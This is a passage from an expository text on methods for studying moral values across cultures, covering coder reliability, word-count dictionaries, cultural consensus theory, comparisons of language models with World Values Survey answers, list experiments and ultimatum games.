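It equals 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Across all seven behaviours it was 0.58, which researchers conventionally call moderate. It ranged from 0.75 for property down to 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, where the codes compared as follows:

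| | Third coder: present | Third coder: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Authors: present | 22 | 37 |
| Authors: absent | 148 | 1,219 |

The coders agreed on 1,241 paragraphs, or 87%. But both sides usually chose "absent", so chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement, and kappa is (0.870 − 0.849) / (1 − 0.849) ≈ 0.14. Curry and colleagues attributed the low agreement to the third coder, who had counted sharing in general, while the codebook covered only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three discussed every discrepancy until they agreed.

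The initial figures are a better guide to reliability than the agreement reached after discussion, which does not show that three new coders would reach the same result. The third coder also never saw the other 2,034 paragraphs, so could not have noticed anything the authors missed there. In the authors' favour, the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained approval, and never about whether to code it as approval or condemnation.

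### What sixty societies approve of

In the end, 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments about the seven behaviours, and 961 of them were favourable.

| Behaviour | Favourable judgments | Societies with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
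| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |

The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Frequencies did not differ significantly between regions. Curry and colleagues concluded that the seven behaviours are plausible candidates for universal moral rules, and that the data do not support extreme forms of relativism.

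Fairness in dividing disputed resources was found in 15% of societies, but the other 85% may also value it. Ethnographers wrote about whatever interested them, and if none of them mentioned how a people settled disputes over land, there was nothing to code. The researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, with a correlation of 0.43, and expect that fuller coverage would have revealed more.

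Other researchers have wrongly treated missing records as evidence that a belief was absent. In 2019 a team led by Harvey Whitehouse, Curry's co-author, reported that complex societies arose before belief in gods who punish immorality. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the team had counted gaps in the historical record as absence of this belief, and that the result did not hold when they treated the gaps as unknown. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a 2023 study of religion in 15 cultures, lists systematic gaps among the biases of coded databases, along with unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. Under some schemes, for instance, a god could count as moralising only if people also believed it had created the world.

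Missing evidence also limits the case for universal values. Of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour, 156 are blank, and in any of these the society might be indifferent to the behaviour or condemn it. Evidence on fairness, measured as dividing disputed resources, comes from only nine societies. If 28% of the world's societies disapproved of the practice, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about one time in twenty. For property, with evidence from 54 societies, the share of disapproving societies that could be missed that often is about 5%. The universal claim is therefore much better supported for property than for fairness. Curry and colleagues did not formally code for indifference. When a reviewer asked, they replied that they would have noticed any explicit case and had seen none. But ethnographers rarely report that people have no opinion about something.

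### Approval and priority

Two societies can approve of all seven behaviours and still have very different moral codes if they rank the behaviours differently. The philosopher David Wong gave an example from ancient China in a comment published with the article. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. A later Confucian, Xunzi, held that a son should follow righteousness even against his father. A coder would have recorded the same two values for both men, since both valued family and presumably neither approved of stealing sheep.

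Curry and colleagues agree that their data cannot show how societies rank values, since they coded only whether a value was present. Their impression from reading was that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that in some a duty of revenge outweighed the wish to keep the peace. The theory predicts such differences, though the study did not test this prediction. According to the theory, people give most weight to the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most, so a society of scattered herding families should rank values differently from a trading city.

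The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what evidence would refute the theory. Some utilitarians deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for whole societies with such views and found none, and that a few dissenters may be outliers. That answer is reasonable for a claim about what most people in a society believe. But under the theory, people can also condemn cooperation when it obstructs a larger form of cooperation, and the researchers explained the Chuuk thief similarly, as a case of boldness outranking property. This latitude could let a researcher explain away many real counter-examples.

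Bloom also pointed out that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. In reply, Curry and colleagues proposed that sexual morality is cooperation about sex. They suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that monogamy reduces conflict by sharing out partners equally, which might explain why people have condemned divorce. For now, the seven values do not explain why Indians and Swedes disagree about divorce, because both peoples could approve of every item on the list.

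A list drawn up in advance can also miss values that no theorist thought of. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether existing frameworks cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. It instead uses AI to derive categories from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

### A dictionary for 256 societies

Curry and colleagues stopped at 60 societies because hand-coding is slow. Alfano and colleagues used a computer to cover the rest of the archive. They collected the 9,653 paragraphs indexed under "Ethics", about 1.6 million words from 256 societies. Another 75 societies in the archive had no such paragraphs.

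Their program counts words. The researchers and five colleagues listed terms that people use for keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, and expanded the lists with a database of related words. They deleted irrelevant suggestions, such as words related to "member" in the sense of a body part. The final dictionary includes "clan" under family and "split the difference" under fairness. A paragraph's score for fairness is the percentage of its words that appear on the fairness list. Most paragraphs scored zero on any given list, and the average score was 0.92% for family and 0.04% for fairness. Scores differed only slightly between regions and between ways of making a living, such as herding and farming.

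To check the method, the researchers used the scores to predict the earlier hand-coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The predictions were right about 80% of the time. However, human coders had found family values in only 138 of the paragraphs, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 94% of the time without detecting any of them. The researchers' program identified 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 others, so about four in five of its detections were wrong. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

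These errors also affect the results for whole societies. The program detected fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while hand-coding found it in 15%. It detected bravery in 92%, compared with 53% by hand, partly because the new list also included generosity. Across all 256 societies, the figures ranged from 47% for fairness to 90% for group loyalty. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that these are overestimates, but argue that the program probably exaggerates by about the same amount in the 196 new societies, because moral words are about equally common in both sets of texts. They conclude that the true frequencies are similar too. Similar word frequencies are weak evidence for this, since the same word can express a moral value in one ethnography and a fact about kinship in another. The researchers suggest hand-coding a sample of the new paragraphs, which would test their argument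 directly.

Word counts also cannot distinguish approval from condemnation. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues consider this a minor problem because 99.9% of the earlier hand-coded judgments were favourable, but those judgments came from the first 60 societies. The machine-reading study therefore provides no new evidence that the other 196 approve of the seven behaviours.

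The passages that the researchers read themselves are more revealing. Greek shepherds admired a thief whom nobody caught, and Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal. The !Kung of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values, not as rejection of any of them. This interpretation fits the thieves, whom people admired for their daring, better than the !Kung, who seem to have placed little value on warlike bravery.

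*The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor built from crowd-sourced annotations of texts. A better dictionary may reduce the false detections, but it will still be applied to what ethnographers wrote about other people's morals, mostly in English. The archive also cannot show how far the old and the young, or men and women, disagreed, because its material is organised by society. Its accounts have only as much authority as each ethnographer had to speak for the people described.

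## Testing whether a group shares one set of answers

Ladd's transcripts cannot show whether other Navajos would have agreed with his informants. Romney, Weller and Batchelder had the disputes over Samoa and Tepoztlán in mind when they proposed a way to test such agreement in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Their *cultural consensus theory* is a statistical model that infers a group's shared answers, and each informant's knowledge of them, from the pattern of agreement among informants.

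The theory treats agreement as a sign of knowledge. Tennis players give more similar answers to questions about tennis than other people do, because most players know the right answers. The anthropologist James Boster found the same pattern among the Aguaruna of Peru when he led them through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with everyone else were also the most consistent when he asked them again. Boster could therefore tell who knew the plants well without knowing the correct names himself.

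### Grading a test without the answer key

The data form a table with a row for each informant and a column for each question. Every question has L possible answers, so L is 2 for true-false questions. The researcher wants to learn the *answer key*, which is the culture's correct answer to each question, and each informant's *competence* D, the probability that he or she knows an answer without guessing. The model makes three assumptions:

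- *Common truth:* one answer key applies to every informant.
- *Local independence:* informants answer independently, so their answers resemble each other only because of the key.
- *Homogeneity of items:* each informant has the same competence on every question, which means that the questions are equally hard.

In the basic version, people who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess any of the L options. Informants i and j can then give the same answer in four ways:

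- Both know it, with probability DᵢDⱼ.
- Only i knows it and j guesses correctly, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L.
- Only j knows it and i guesses correctly, with probability Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L.
- Neither knows it and they make the same guess, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L.

These add up to

probability of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

The researcher can observe how often two informants match, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the product of their competences:

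DᵢDⱼ = (L × share of matches − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose Ana has a competence of 0.8 and Ben has 0.5. On true-false questions, their answers match with probability 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. A researcher who sees 70% of their answers match can calculate the product of their competences, 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, but can't tell who knows more. Adding a third informant, Carla, lets the researcher estimate each person's competence. If Carla matches Ana 70% of the time and Ben 62.5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.4 for Ana and Carla and 0.25 for Ben and Carla. Ana's competence squared is then 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8, and Ben and Carla each have 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

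With more informants, there are many more pairs than competences to estimate. Forty-one people have 41 competences but form 820 pairs, and because of chance, no set of competences will fit every pair exactly. Researchers therefore apply factor analysis to informants instead of questions to find the competences whose products come closest to the corrected agreements.

They then infer the answer key with Bayes' theorem. On a true-false question, an informant is right with probability (1 + D)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − D)/2. If both answers start out equally likely, each informant who says "true" multiplies the odds that "true" is correct by (1 + D)/(1 − D). This factor is 9 for Ana and 3 each for Ben and Carla. If Ana says "true" and the other two say "false", the odds are 9 to 3 × 3, which is even, whereas a majority vote would choose "false".

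Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The model's estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with their real scores, and it recovered every answer except one. It got that answer wrong because most students wrongly thought that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. With data from only four students, two of them poor scorers, the model recovered 37 of the 40 answers.

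Romney and colleagues calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of true-false questions at a confidence level of 99%. So small a sample can be enough because the consensus model assumes that each question has only one right answer. World Values Survey teams need over a thousand respondents to estimate what share of people holds each opinion.

### Checking for a single key

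If there is one answer key, one factor should account for nearly all the agreement. A factor's *eigenvalue* measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. By a common rule, the largest eigenvalue should be at least three times the next. For the 41 students, the largest was 13.95 and the next was 2.71, a ratio of about five. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999) lists two further conditions: average competence should be reasonably high, and nobody's should be negative.

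These checks can show that people lack a belief researchers thought they shared. In a Guatemalan town, 24 women sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. One factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. When 23 informants sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent set of beliefs about the hot-cold system, which many writers had described as a shared belief in Latin America.

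The three-to-one threshold is only a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) applied a version of the theory to several datasets with ratios between 2.6 and 2.8, including two on American state capitals, and that version still performed well. A high ratio can also be misleading. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) analysed US senators' votes on 19 issues of interest to trade unions. The largest factor was 25 times as large as the next, but more than half the senators had negative competences. Voting followed party lines, so the dominant factor reflected a conflict between two camps.

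A group split into two camps can pass all three checks if the camps agree on most questions. Suppose 24 informants answer 40 true-false questions about right and wrong. Thirteen belong to a strict church and eleven don't. Everyone within a camp gives the same answers, and the camps disagree on ten questions, including whether divorce is wrong. People from different camps match on 75% of the questions, or 0.5 after the correction for guessing. The largest eigenvalue is then just over three times the next, and every estimated competence is above 0.8. The model picks the churchgoers' answer to all ten disputed questions, with odds of more than 100,000 to 1 on each. If the sample had instead included eleven churchgoers and thirteen others, the model would have picked the opposite answers with the same odds. The odds are this high because the model treats each churchgoer's answer as independent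 evidence of a single correct answer.

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer an alternative to the eigenvalue rule. They measure how much better the answer key and the competences predict people's answers than guessing would. This is easier to interpret than a ratio, but in the example the church's key would still predict about 89% of all answers, compared with 50% by guessing, so researchers would have to look at the answers question by question to notice the split.

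Estimated differences in competence also need to be tested. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) warns that the model's estimates can vary substantially between equally competent people, and provides a test for whether the differences are larger than luck would produce. Without such a test, a researcher might mistake the luckiest guessers for the most competent informants.

### Moral dissent is not ignorance

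The model was built for knowledge that people can get wrong, such as the names of plants. But a woman who says that divorce is acceptable in a village that condemns it may know exactly what her neighbours think. The model would still treat her answer as a bad guess and lower her estimated competence. If she rejected most of the village's moral code, the estimate could come out negative, which the model does not allow. Romney and colleagues said that their method was for shared beliefs, and that data on idiosyncratic preferences needed other models. The boundary between beliefs and preferences is not sharp, though. As evidence that related methods worked, they cited a study in which people's agreement with the consensus on how parents should discipline children helped predict which families used corporal punishment.

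A researcher can avoid penalising dissenters by asking about the perceived norm. "Most people here think divorce is wrong" is either true or false, and a dissenter can know which as well as anyone. But the model identifies only the answer that informants agree on. On the imaginary island where most people wrongly believe that their neighbours condemn divorce, the model would probably mark the statement as true, for the same reason that it put Burton in *Spartacus*.

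People may also agree only in what they are willing to say in public. Aunger quotes the anthropologist Roger Keesing's warning that consensus values may be shared only "in surface observance", while serving some people's interests at the expense of others'. If everyone repeats what the elders say, the model will estimate high competence and produce a clear answer key, because the answers don't show whether people believe what they say or are deferring to the elders.

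### Agreement without culture

Aunger also questioned whether the method gives stable results. In the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 450 people from several ethnic groups reported which foods they avoided. Aunger reanalysed the data in several ways, for instance by leaving out the youngest informants, using different questions, or coding the answers differently. The set of supposedly shared beliefs changed significantly each time. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group produced nearly as much variation as samples from different groups.

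Aunger acknowledges that some of these manipulations, such as recoding answers as missing, were irregular and that the method's users would object to them. The result for random samples is harder to dismiss, although it may arise partly because neighbouring peoples avoid similar foods. It is a problem for anyone who attributes a taboo to a particular people on the evidence of a few informants.

Aunger also objected that the level of agreement about a belief doesn't show whether it is cultural. Americans have no traditional system for classifying foods as hot or cold, but in a study by Boster and Weller they classified foods as consistently as members of a group that does have one. The Americans seem to have relied on each food's spiciness and serving temperature. Conversely, ideas about hot and cold remedies have spread from person to person since Hippocrates, yet people in Guatemala disagree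 about them. Aunger therefore proposed calling a belief cultural if people learn it from others, however many hold it, and describing how it is distributed.

The examples suggest that agreement about moral values doesn't prove that people share a tradition. People everywhere might condemn a murder because they can all see the harm, not because they learned to condemn it from a common source. This is less of a problem for a researcher who only wants to know whether a group agrees. But Aunger also objects that the word "competence" implies ranking people by how close they come to an ideal member of the group. On moral questions, that means ranking people higher for conforming.

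### Allowing several answer keys

Mueller and Veinott dealt with camps by estimating the number of answer keys from the data. Their program assigns people to groups at random and works out each group's most likely answers. It then moves each person to the group whose answers fit best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers run the program with one group, two groups and so on, then choose the number of groups using a measure that rewards accuracy but penalises each extra group. For the senators, the program found four groups without using party membership. Two contained only Republicans, and the other two were almost entirely Democratic.

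Mueller and Veinott found a single answer key for contagion in the Guatemalan data, as Romney and colleagues had, but they found two for hot and cold remedies, each shared by one group of informants. The groups agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about 14. For those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other did the opposite. The program had formed the groups without using the answers about contagion, so this pattern is good evidence that the disagreement was systematic. Romney and colleagues had looked for a second culture by re-analysing only the 12 informants with positive values, but had not found one.

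*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) builds several answer keys into the theory. In its model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three correlations: each person's with their own camp's key, and the one between the two keys. If both people correlate at 0.8 with their own key, their answers should correlate at 0.64 when they share a key, but only at 0.32 when their keys correlate at 0.5. Several keys therefore produce several sizeable factors. Instead of using a fixed ratio, researchers plot the eigenvalues to see where they drop sharply, and check whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. The model also estimates each person's tendency to choose high or extreme numbers, which helps with the response styles that complicate surveys.

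The researcher still has to specify the number of camps before fitting this model. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, extend it to estimate that number from the data. Both versions assign each person to exactly one camp, but a person may side with different camps on different questions. A Filipino Catholic might follow the bishops when she thinks about her own marriage but not when she advises a sister with a violent husband. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, in *When there is more than one answer key*, studied a similar mixture in beliefs about bleeding after childbirth in Matlab, Bangladesh. People there could draw on personal experience, informal learning and schooling, so the researchers also considered how much each person relied on each source.

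*Political cultures* (2019) uses a related model to describe each country in the World Values Survey as a mixture of subcultures that occur across the world. It finds that the degree of consensus varies substantially between countries. Models with several answer keys are fairer to moral dissenters than the original theory if enough dissenters give similar answers to form a group, but a lone dissenter still appears ignorant.

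### Ten countries and ten language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. They also asked ten language models how someone from each country would answer. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and several smaller or older systems, all of them well behind the best models of late 2026. They gave each model six differently worded prompts, producing 60 sets of answers per country.

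Pothugunta and Lalor did not use the formula for knowing and guessing. They calculated how strongly respondents' answers correlated and derived each respondent's competence from the largest factor. They then averaged the answers, giving more weight to respondents with higher competence, and rounded the result to get a consensus answer. They compared the models with the people in two ways:

- *Consensus consistency* is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer equals the people's.
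- *Difference in variance explained* is the share of variance that the largest factor accounts for among the models, minus the corresponding share among the people. A positive number means that the models agree with one another more than the people do.

Pothugunta and Lalor identify three patterns. In *consensus inflation*, the models match the people's answers but agree with one another too much. In a *heterogeneity gap*, the models agree with one another too much and often give different answers from the people. In a *consensus gap*, the models match few of the people's answers and agree with one another too little. The table gives averages for five domains, separately for countries that Pothugunta and Lalor class as multi-culture and single-culture.

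| Domain | Consistency, multi-culture | Consistency, single-culture | Difference in variance, multi-culture | Difference in variance, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Science and technology | 0.360 | 0.480 | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.440 | 0.360 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Ethical values | 0.337 | 0.495 | −0.101 | −0.216 |

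The models showed consensus inflation on religious values. They matched every consensus answer in the multi-culture countries and four in five in the others, but made each country look more united than it was. On ethical values, which include the questions about justifiable acts, the models showed a consensus gap. They matched between a third and a half of the consensus answers and agreed with one another less than people did. Part of this disagreement may come from the smallest models, which fitted the consensus structure especially poorly in this domain.

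The gap between the models' scores on religion and ethics probably exaggerates how much better they understood religion. An answer counts as consistent only if it exactly matches the people's consensus, so answering 5 when the consensus is 6 scores no better than answering 1. Exact matches are harder on the ten-point justifiability scale than on the survey's yes-or-no questions about religious belief.

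The measure of agreement also misses differences in how permissive people are. If one person rates three acts 4, 2 and 1 and another rates them 8, 4 and 2, their answers correlate perfectly, although the second person is far more permissive. High agreement within a country can therefore mean that people rank acts in the same order, even if they disagree about whether a particular act is acceptable. Pothugunta and Lalor also ignore whether a respondent's value on the largest factor is positive or negative, which is what revealed the two parties in the Senate.

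Some of the survey's questions have no shared answer. Pothugunta and Lalor's main example of a consensus gap is happiness and well-being, a topic that includes a question about how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food. Respondents from a hungry family and a well-fed one can give different answers that are both correct, so these differences aren't evidence about their culture.

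Agreement among the models is also difficult to interpret, because answers from six prompts to the same program are not independent. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) similarly used one language model in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, instructing it to answer moral dilemmas as a young, a middle-aged, an older and a typical citizen of each of 20 countries. Every country's four personas passed a consensus test, although they split on about one dilemma in ten. Since the same model produced all four sets of answers, passing the test is poor evidence that the country's people agree.

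Pothugunta and Lalor labelled countries "single-culture" or "multi-culture" using an index of the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. The index is 0.011 in Japan and 0.168 in Germany, both labelled single-culture, and 0.491 in the United States and 0.657 in Peru, both labelled multi-culture. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two kinds of country did not differ significantly on either measure for religious or ethical values. Pothugunta and Lalor did not report whether people in either kind of country had one set of moral answers or several. Ethnic diversity is an uncertain guide to this, since van Pinxteren found similar answers across Botswana's ethnic groups, and an ethnically uniform country can still divide sharply over religion.

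## Values that people cannot or will not state

Surveys, interviews and tests of consensus all begin with what people say. *Opacity* is the gap between the values that guide a group and what its members can or will tell a researcher. It has at least four causes:

- Fear or politeness keeps people from saying what they think.
- People are wrong about what others in their society think.
- People follow a rule that they have never put into words.
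- The question depends on a concept that has no equivalent in the respondent's language.

Researchers need to know whether people cannot state a value or will not, because the remedies differ. A promise of anonymity may help respondents who are afraid to answer, but it does not help those who have never put the rules they live by into words.

### Fear and politeness

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of what other people will accept. Survey researchers worry about a related problem, *social desirability bias*, in which respondents adjust their answers to make a good impression. A woman who condemns divorce while her mother-in-law listens may be doing both.

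The direction of the bias is not always clear. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. A man might say yes to please researchers from foreign universities, or no to avoid his neighbours' disapproval if they learned his answer.

A *list experiment* lets people reveal an opinion without admitting to it. Suppose researchers want to know how many villagers accept divorce. They divide the villagers at random into two groups. People in one group read three statements about ordinary local controversies and say only how many they agree with. People in the other group read the same three statements plus "Divorce is acceptable", and also give only a number. If the average is 1.7 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, then

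share who accept divorce = 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6

or 60%. The extra statement adds one to the count of everyone who agrees with it and nothing to anyone else's, and random assignment makes the two groups' answers to the other statements about equal on average. If only 35% of villagers accepted divorce when asked directly, about a quarter of the village would seem to be hiding its opinion. The researchers still could not say who was hiding it, except that anyone who agreed with all four statements or with none has given the answer away.

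Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in an online survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35. Their three ordinary statements were about hiring Saudis before foreigners, unemployment insurance and the minimum wage. Support for letting women work outside the home was 80% by the list method and 82% by direct questioning, so there was no sign that many men were misreporting their views when asked directly.

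List experiments are imprecise, however. If the men's counts had a standard deviation of about 0.9, the estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with about three for the direct question. The result rules out large-scale concealment, but a few per cent of the men could have been hiding their views. List experiments can also detect concealment. In a 2017 American study by Katherine Coffman and colleagues, people were about two-thirds more likely to express disapproval of an openly gay manager when a similar method hid their individual answers.

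### Mistaken beliefs about other people

People can answer honestly and still misdescribe their society, because they misjudge their neighbours. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. As an example of such misjudgement, Bursztyn and colleagues mention that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

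In their main experiment, the researchers looked for the same mistake in Riyadh. They brought 500 married men to a hotel in groups of about 30, each drawn from one part of the city. On average, a man knew half of the others in his group. The men answered on their own phones whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, with the chairs arranged so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Although 87% had agreed, the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

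Next, a randomly chosen half of the men saw the true figures for their group. Every man could then either take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Bursztyn and colleagues phoned the men again three to five months later.

| Outcome | Men who saw no figures | Men who saw the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
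| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |

Chance could explain the difference in the last row, but probably not the others. The men learned only about other men's opinions from the figures, so the experiment is good evidence that perceived norms affect conduct. Some men may also have changed their own opinions, which the researchers did not ask about again.

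The term "pluralistic ignorance" slightly overstates the mistake, because even the men who guessed too low often expected a majority to agree, as did the average man in the national survey. In the follow-up calls, however, men who had seen no figures guessed that only 44% of people in their neighbourhood would agree. They may have been thinking of different neighbours from those at the hotel, or guessing less carefully without a prize.

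In a further survey of 703 men in 2020, those who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, while those who discussed it very often were off by only 4 points. Rarely discussing the subject may lead men to underestimate support, but the causation may also run the other way, because a man who expects disapproval has a reason to keep quiet.

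The underestimation may not extend to every question about women's work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely reproduced the underestimation, but the patterns were markedly different on three questions about how women's employment affects the family.

These results also make it harder to infer values from conduct. Four out of five young Saudi husbands thought women should be free to work outside the home, yet only 4% of the men in the 2018 national survey had a wife who did. An observer who saw only how few wives did so might reasonably conclude that their husbands thought it wrong.

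### Asking about perceived norms

Some surveys ask about perceived norms as well as personal values. The GLOBE project, an international study of leadership and culture that Robert House began in the 1990s, made a similar distinction when it surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. Managers rated their society on nine dimensions of culture, both as it is (the "as is" questions) and as it ought to be (the "should be" questions). Across societies, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated on seven of the nine dimensions, meaning that societies that reported practising something more tended to value it less. The correlation was about −0.6 for uncertainty avoidance, which is roughly reliance on rules and planning to prevent surprises. Only gender egalitarianism had a clearly positive correlation.

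Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn argued in 2009 that "should be" answers partly express how strongly people want more of something, which depends on how much they already have. The negative correlations therefore do not necessarily mean that people reject their own culture. Managers in a chaotic country and in a heavily regulated one might want the same amount of order, but the first group would call for more rules and the second for fewer. The country with less order would then appear to value it more.

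Neither set of answers quite measures a perceived norm. Many of the "as is" questions ask what people do, but people may all expect behavior that few of them achieve. The "should be" questions ask what respondents want for society, which can differ from what they value in their own lives.

Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, separated the two more clearly. They asked 1,456 students in eight countries how important certain values were to them personally, and whether their society expected them to strive for each value or left them free to choose. The students also rated how wrong suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion were. Each student answered one of two versions of the questionnaire, which covered different values.

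Students who personally put openness to change above tradition, conformity and security were more lenient, with correlations between this preference and strictness of −0.38 in one version and −0.53 in the other. What individual students thought society expected was almost unrelated to their leniency (correlations of −0.10 and −0.01). Country averages of both ratings predicted attitudes. Adding a country's average personal values to the model explained a further 7% and 4% of the variance in the two versions, while adding its average perceived expectations explained a further 2% in each. Because the study covered only eight countries and the two averages were closely correlated, it provides little evidence about which matters more at the level of a whole culture.

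Personal values are the better predictor of an individual's moral attitudes. Perceived norms seem to matter more for behaviour that others can see, although the Saudi experiment did not compare the two directly. Personal opinion still mattered in that experiment. Among men who saw no figures, 11% of those opposed to women working outside the home signed their wives up, compared with 23% of the whole group. But 87% were in favour and only 23% signed up, so a man's opinion was a poor guide to what he would do. A researcher who wants to explain blame or visible conduct has good reason to ask about perceived norms too, especially as Chiu and colleagues found that such norms accounted for cultural differences in blame.

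### Rules that people follow without stating them

Many people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule, and moral rules can work the same way. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe experiments in which Americans with no legal training ignored a driver's intentions when judging speeding, but not when judging reckless driving. In another experiment, students held a truck driver more liable for hitting a cyclist if the trip was for business. Probably few participants could have stated either rule beforehand, but the researchers could detect the rules by changing one detail of a story and seeing whether the judgments changed.

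Another method is to watch what people do with real money. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide a sum with an anonymous partner. They split the money as proposed if the partner accepts, and neither gets anything if the partner refuses. A partner who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies and published the first comparison in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused even a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people offered more than half and their partners often refused, which makes sense where accepting a large gift creates an obligation.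 How much a society's people used markets and how much they gained by cooperating outside the family together explained about two-thirds of the variation in average offers.

Games have clear advantages as a measure of moral values because generosity costs the player money, often part of a day's wages, and players can show a sense of fairness without having a word for it. But players can make high offers for reasons other than fairness. Suppose a proposer has 100 coins and expects partners to refuse an offer of 20 half the time but never to refuse an offer of 50. Offering 20 earns the proposer 40 coins on average and offering 50 earns 50, so even a completely selfish proposer would divide the money equally. In the *dictator game*, the partner cannot refuse, so the proposer no longer has this selfish reason to share.

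It is harder to know what players think the game is about. The Orma of Kenya played a related game in which players contribute to a common pot. They compared it to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as a school, and contributed generously. Players elsewhere may have had no such custom to compare it with. The Hadza of Tanzania share meat widely but made low offers. Hunters may share because others demand it, and so keep more when nobody can see. If so, the game is a good measure of their private inclinations but a poor one of their norm for sharing meat. In 2008, Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking found little connection between how generous the Tsimane of Bolivia were in games and in everyday life.

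A game therefore measures how people apply their values, expectations and fears to one unusual situation. The results are useful evidence of how people act when they are anonymous, but researchers need separate knowledge of the society to tell which value, if any, an offer of 26% reflects.

### Concepts without an equivalent

A respondent may be willing to answer and know her own views but lack the concept the question relies on. A researcher can wrongly assume that a foreign word matches an English one, or can exaggerate the difference between them. Keesing (1989), in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts*, warned that fieldworkers who know a language only partly and are drawn to the exotic may mistake conventional metaphors for metaphysical beliefs. A visitor to England could make the same error by concluding from the phrase "she broke his heart" that the English believe love physically damages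 the heart.

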